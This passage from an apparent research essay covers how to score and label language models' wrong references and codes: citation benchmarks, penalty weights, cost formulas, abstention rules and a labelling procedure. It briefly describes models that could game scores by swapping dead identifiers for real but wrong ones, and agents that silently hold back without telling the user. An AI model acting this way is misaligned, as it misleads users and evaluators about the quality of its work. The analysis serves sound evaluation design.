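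None of these studies followed patients or insurance claims to see what effect a wrong code had. The closest is a small study from Lausanne by Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues, *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*. Five doctors and nurses rated a medical model's codes for 200 fictitious emergency patients. They considered only 2% of the answers acceptable in relevance and completeness, but rated 98% highly for absence of harm. Because there were no real patients or bills, they could only rate the harm they expected.

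### Drug codes

There is very little evidence on drug codes. No one appears to have published a test of how often language models invent NDC or RxNorm codes or give the code for a different drug. Lee and Lindsey collected NDC codes but then narrowed their main tests to diagnoses, and Born and colleagues left drugs out.

The only figures come from Lunardi and colleagues, who included ATC, an international system that groups drugs by the part of the body they act on and their chemistry. Llama-3.1-70B did best again, giving the right code for 1,902 of 6,799 descriptions (28.0%). This result may not apply to NDC, because NDC codes identify specific products, while ATC codes identify substances or groups of substances.

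An NDC has three parts, which identify the company, the product and the package, and the effect of an error probably depends on which part is wrong. A wrong package number might mean the same pills in a bigger bottle. A wrong product number could mean a different strength or another of the company's drugs. An NDC has no check digit of its own, so nothing in the number would reveal either mistake.

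A related error occurs with drug names. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly misidentified Monomil XL, a British brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. In three cases, it implied that the drug contained clopidogrel (which prevents blood clots), was a calcium channel blocker (a type of blood pressure drug) or was an opioid. The record had the correct name each time, so looking it up in an official drug list would have given the right ingredient.

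## How should an evaluation score each kind?

Two models can make the same number of errors but cause very different problems for their users. Suppose models A and B each give 1,000 references, of which 900 are correct. A's 100 errors are 80 unresolvable references and 20 wrong-object ones, while B's are 20 unresolvable and 80 wrong-object.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| References that are correct | 90% | 90% |
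| References that resolve | 92% | 98% |
| Wrong references among those that resolve | 2.2% (20 of 920) | 8.2% (80 of 980) |

A and B tie on the number of correct references, and B has more references that resolve. But A is much better for someone who deletes every reference that fails a lookup, because B's remaining references are nearly four times as likely to be wrong as A's.

### What existing evaluations count

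The large test of links from search-equipped models counted only dead links, so its method would rank B above A. When Liu and colleagues measured ChatGPT's legal citations, they counted nonexistent cases and mismatched case names the same way, so A and B would tie. The *Lancet* audit was based on whether the described article existed, so its ranking would depend on the titles the models gave.

*CiteAudit* puts both kinds in one category, for identifiers that are "invalid or assigned to a different work". It judges each reference either real or fake, and a real one must match on every essential field, including the identifier. A reference is therefore judged fake whether it has a dead DOI, another paper's DOI or an invented title.

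The checker that comes with the benchmark may not apply this rule fully. Under its published instructions, the judging model receives a reference's title, authors, venue and year, but not its identifier, and should accept the reference if the title and authors match a search result. A reference that describes a paper correctly but gives another paper's DOI could therefore pass. We can't tell how often this happened, because the results give only overall totals and the test set groups identifier errors with wrong venues and years.

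HALLMARK labels the two kinds separately. Kim and colleagues also report a weighted score, in which a dead DOI counts once, a working DOI with invented details counts twice, and a wholly invented but realistic work counts three times. The weights reflect how hard each error is for a person to find, not how much harm it does.

### A new definition can change the winner

Kim and colleagues also tested how much their rankings depend on what counts as a bad reference. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types cover references to a real work with some details wrong, such as a preprint listed as a conference paper. These types made up 139 of the 519 bad entries in one test set. The researchers scored 20 checkers and variants on this set three times, first treating the 139 entries as errors, then leaving them out, and then treating them as acceptable, so that flagging one counted as a false accusation.

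The table shows the results for the rule-based checker bibtex-updater, alone and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 handling doubtful cases. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for right and wrong verdicts on both good and bad references. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

| Treatment of the 139 entries | bibtex-updater with Sonnet 4.6 | bibtex-updater alone |
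|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| Acceptable | 0.668 | 0.688 |

The combination flagged 138 of the 139 entries, while bibtex-updater alone flagged 83. Those flags helped the combination's score when the entries counted as errors but hurt it when they counted as acceptable, and bibtex-updater then ranked first. Between the two ways of counting, 16 of the 20 checkers changed rank.

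Some of those catches may have required little checking. A simple program that used only surface features, such as the length of each field, caught 39% of the 139 entries without consulting any database. This suggests that the researchers left clues in the entries when they made them.

The re-scoring concerns distorted references. Kim and colleagues didn't test what would happen if wrong-object references counted for more than unresolvable ones.

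Conferences also disagree about what to count. According to Kim and colleagues, the machine learning conference ICML told its 2026 area chairs to call a reference hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. By that rule, a reference with a real title but another paper's DOI isn't a hallucination. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". ACL listed hallucinated references as grounds for rejecting a paper but didn't define them.

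### Equal or unequal penalties

The choice of penalties can make either model look better:

| Penalty | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each wrong reference | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 2 points for wrong-object, 1 for unresolvable | 120 | 180 | A |
| 1 point for wrong-object, 2 for unresolvable | 180 | 120 | B |
| No weights | 80 unresolvable, 20 wrong-object | 20 unresolvable, 80 wrong-object | Depends on the use |

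Equal penalties are simple and reflect that both kinds of reference fail to identify the right source. They also avoid assumptions about harm, which nobody has measured well. But a developer who turned A into B would see no change in the score, even though users who rely on lookups would be left with four times as many errors.

A heavier penalty for wrong-object references makes sense when users check only whether a reference resolves, as billing software mostly does with diagnosis codes. However, this penalty partly measures how full the registry is, so a model that gives PMIDs would score worse than one that gives DOIs, even if both were wrong equally often. A model could also improve its score by giving an identifier that obviously points to nothing whenever it was unsure.

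There are reasons to penalize unresolvable references more heavily instead. A reader may spend an hour searching for a work that doesn't exist. In software, an attacker can later register a package name that an AI invented. But a reader can still find the source if a dead identifier appears beside a correct title, while a code for the wrong disease, given alone, doesn't help the reader find the right one.

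This penalty also rewards models for swapping dead identifiers for live ones. If A replaced its 80 dead identifiers with those of random real works, its penalty would fall from 180 to 100, though just as many references would be wrong.

Separate counts would expose that swap, because the number of wrong-object references would rise from 20 to 100. They also let a hospital and a library apply different weights to the same results. However, they don't produce a ranking when different models do better on different kinds, and people who want a leaderboard will combine them anyway. Rates for rare kinds of error are also imprecise. Separate counts are still the best default, because readers can calculate a weighted total from them but can't recover the counts from the total.

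### What an error costs after checking

Weights are easier to justify when they come from a particular use. The cost of a model's bad references depends on how many get past later checks:

total cost = the sum of *n* × *m* × *c* for each class + *K*

For each class of bad reference, *n* is how many the model produces, *m* is the share that later checks miss, and *c* is the harm from each miss. *K* is the burden of checking, including the time people spend reviewing flagged references.

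Suppose each missed reference of either kind costs $50, each flag takes $5 of somebody's time to settle, and running the checks is free. A lookup catches every unresolvable reference but no wrong-object ones, and it raises no false alarms. A more thorough checker also compares the details. It misses 2.9% of wrong-object references, the share of mismatched case names that GPT-5 missed in the May test of legal citations, and it wrongly flags 5% of the 900 correct references.

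| Check | Missed, A | Missed, B | Flags, A | Flags, B | Total cost, A | Total cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Lookup only | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | $1,400 | $4,100 |
| Lookup and comparison | 0.58 | 2.32 | 144 | 143 | $751 | $829 |

With only a lookup, B costs nearly three times as much as A. Comparing the details reduces the gap from $2,700 to $78. A heavy penalty for wrong-object references could therefore suit users who only do lookups but be far too harsh for users with a better checker.

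The 2.9% applies only to mismatched references, because a comparison can't detect consistent ones. If half of each model's wrong-object references were consistent, about 10 of A's and 41 of B's would go undetected. Total costs would rise to about $1,190 for A and $2,580 for B.

A thorough check isn't always worth its price. If a lawyer had to resolve the flags at $30 each, adding the comparison would raise A's total cost from $3,400 to about $4,360, because most of the extra flags would be false alarms. It would still lower B's total from $4,600 to about $4,400.

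Kim and colleagues choose between checkers using the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. They recommend a low false-positive rate when reviewers have little time, and a high detection rate when a miss is very harmful. For example, if 2% of references are bad, Sonnet 4.6 would catch about nine more bad references per 1,000 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would wrongly flag about 109 more good ones. It would be the better choice only if a miss were at least 12 times as harmful as a false alarm. This ratio is the same for every miss, while the formula above can weight each class differently.

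### Credit for declining to answer

A model can also decline to give a reference it isn't sure about. Suppose model C gives 850 correct references and declines to give the other 150. Its accuracy is 85%, compared with 90% for A and B, although it gives no wrong references. If the evaluation adds a point for each correct reference, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives zero for declining, C scores 850 and A and B each score 800 (900 − 100).

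Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend stating a rule like this in the question, so that the model knows what a mistake costs. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining earns 0, then a model with probability *p* of being right can expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

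The expected score is above zero when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

Current evaluations use several versions of this idea. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a rule that gives partial credit for "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets the points according to how sure the model should be.

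| Rule | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Worth answering if the model is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% sure |
| *I-CALM* | +1 | +0.4 | −1 | 70% sure |
| Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty of 3 | +1 | 0 | −3 | 75% sure |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, with a threshold of 85% | +0.15 | 0 | −0.85 | 85% sure |

None of these rules separates one kind of wrong answer from another, but a test of references could. Suppose an unresolvable reference loses 1 point and a wrong-object reference loses 3. If a fraction *r* of the model's wrong identifiers lead to real things, the average penalty for a wrong identifier is

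*L* = (1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × 3 = 1 + 2*r*

For a nearly full registry such as PubMed, *r* might be 0.9. The average penalty would then be 2.8, so the model should give a PMID only if it is more than 74% sure. If *r* were one third, as in the small Dimensions experiment with DOIs, the model would need to be more than 62.5% sure.

Models don't always follow such rules. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the penalty each time. The models declined more often when the penalty was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Newer models may do better.

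The wording of the instructions can matter much more than the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models at several stages of training. When instructed to answer only if they were at least 75% sure, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. A model that often declines may therefore be responding to the wording rather than the penalty. Moon recommends reporting how often a model declines, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

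A low rate of wrong answers can also be misleading. Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, so a model that declines every question scores a perfect 0%. On the version of the test used before October 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The current version uses a "Net Score", which avoids this problem by giving a model that declines every question zero, the same score as a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

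Models sometimes leave something out without saying so, as with the blank DOIs in the Dimensions experiment. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines a similar problem in AI agents that should hold back from an action. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent did so but gave no sign that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user has nothing to act on. Giving half credit instead barely changed the ranking of the 17 models (rank correlation of 0.96), but full credit changed it more (0.81).

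An evaluation should separately count references that the AI leaves out without saying so. A missing DOI does little harm when the title is correct, but a missing diagnosis code can leave a disease out of the record.

Checkers can also decline to give a verdict, as bibtex-updater did on 154 of the 1,119 entries in HALLMARK's main test. Kim and colleagues report bibtex-updater's results in three ways so that a checker can't look better by skipping hard cases.

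| Treatment of entries without a verdict | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Counted as good | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Counted as bad | 98.7% | 14.0% |

### How to label a reference

Scores are unreliable if the labels behind them are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that they had labelled 52 real papers as hallucinated, and corrected the labels. They then asked three language models to judge those papers along with 80 hallucinated citations from real incidents. The majority verdict was right for 97.5% of the hallucinated citations but only 32.7% of the real papers, so a vote among models would have repeated most of the original mistakes.

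A written record of each lookup makes such errors easier to find. The following procedure would work for most kinds of reference:

1. Save the reference exactly as the model wrote it, with the date and the surrounding text or request. Without that context, nobody can recognize a consistent wrong reference.
2. Look up the identifier in the registry that issued it. Write down the registry's name, the date and the result, and keep "no such entry" separate from "the lookup failed".
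3. If the lookup finds something, copy its title, authors and other details, and the date the entry was created.
4. Search for the described work separately, by title, in at least two databases. Treat a preprint and its published version as the same work.
5. Have two people choose a label from the table below without seeing each other's choice. If they can't settle a disagreement, label the reference "undetermined".

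| What the record shows | Label |
|---|---|
| The identifier leads to the work meant, and the details match | Correct |
| The identifier leads to the work meant, but some details are wrong | Distorted |
| The registry has no such identifier | Unresolvable, with a note on whether the described work exists |
| The identifier leads to another work, and the details clash | Wrong-object, mismatched |
| The identifier leads to another work, and only the context shows the error | Wrong-object, consistent |
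| There is no identifier, and thorough searches find no such work | Unresolvable |
| The lookup failed, or the evidence is unclear | Undetermined |

If a reference has no identifier but a search finds the work, the evaluation should score the reference "correct" if its details match the work and "distorted" if they don't. Finding an unsupported citation also requires reading the source.

The second step needs care because a lookup can fail for reasons unrelated to the reference. Kim and colleagues designed bibtex-updater to treat a DOI as dead only if the DOI service rejects it. If the service forwards the request and the publisher's website blocks it, the DOI may be fine. Lookups can also fail when a database changes its access rules. OpenAlex began requiring an access key in early 2026, so requests without one stopped working.

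The dates matter most when strangers can add entries to the registry, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. From the package's creation date, an evaluator could tell that the name pointed to nothing when a model first wrote it, even though the package now exists, and could report both results.

The "undetermined" label keeps doubtful cases in the count. In *CiteAudit*, at least two of the researchers reviewed each reference and dropped any they couldn't agree on. Dropping these references makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes some of the hardest cases and hides how many there were. An evaluator who keeps the doubtful cases can report a range. If 60 of 1,000 references are wrong and 40 are undetermined, the error rate is between 6% and 10%.

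Dropping doubtful cases can also distort comparisons between fields. Kim and colleagues found that bibtex-updater gave no verdict on 71% of good biomedical references, compared with about 14% of all entries in the main machine learning test. A comparison based only on references that received a verdict would leave out most of the good biomedical ones and make the error rate in biomedicine look too high.
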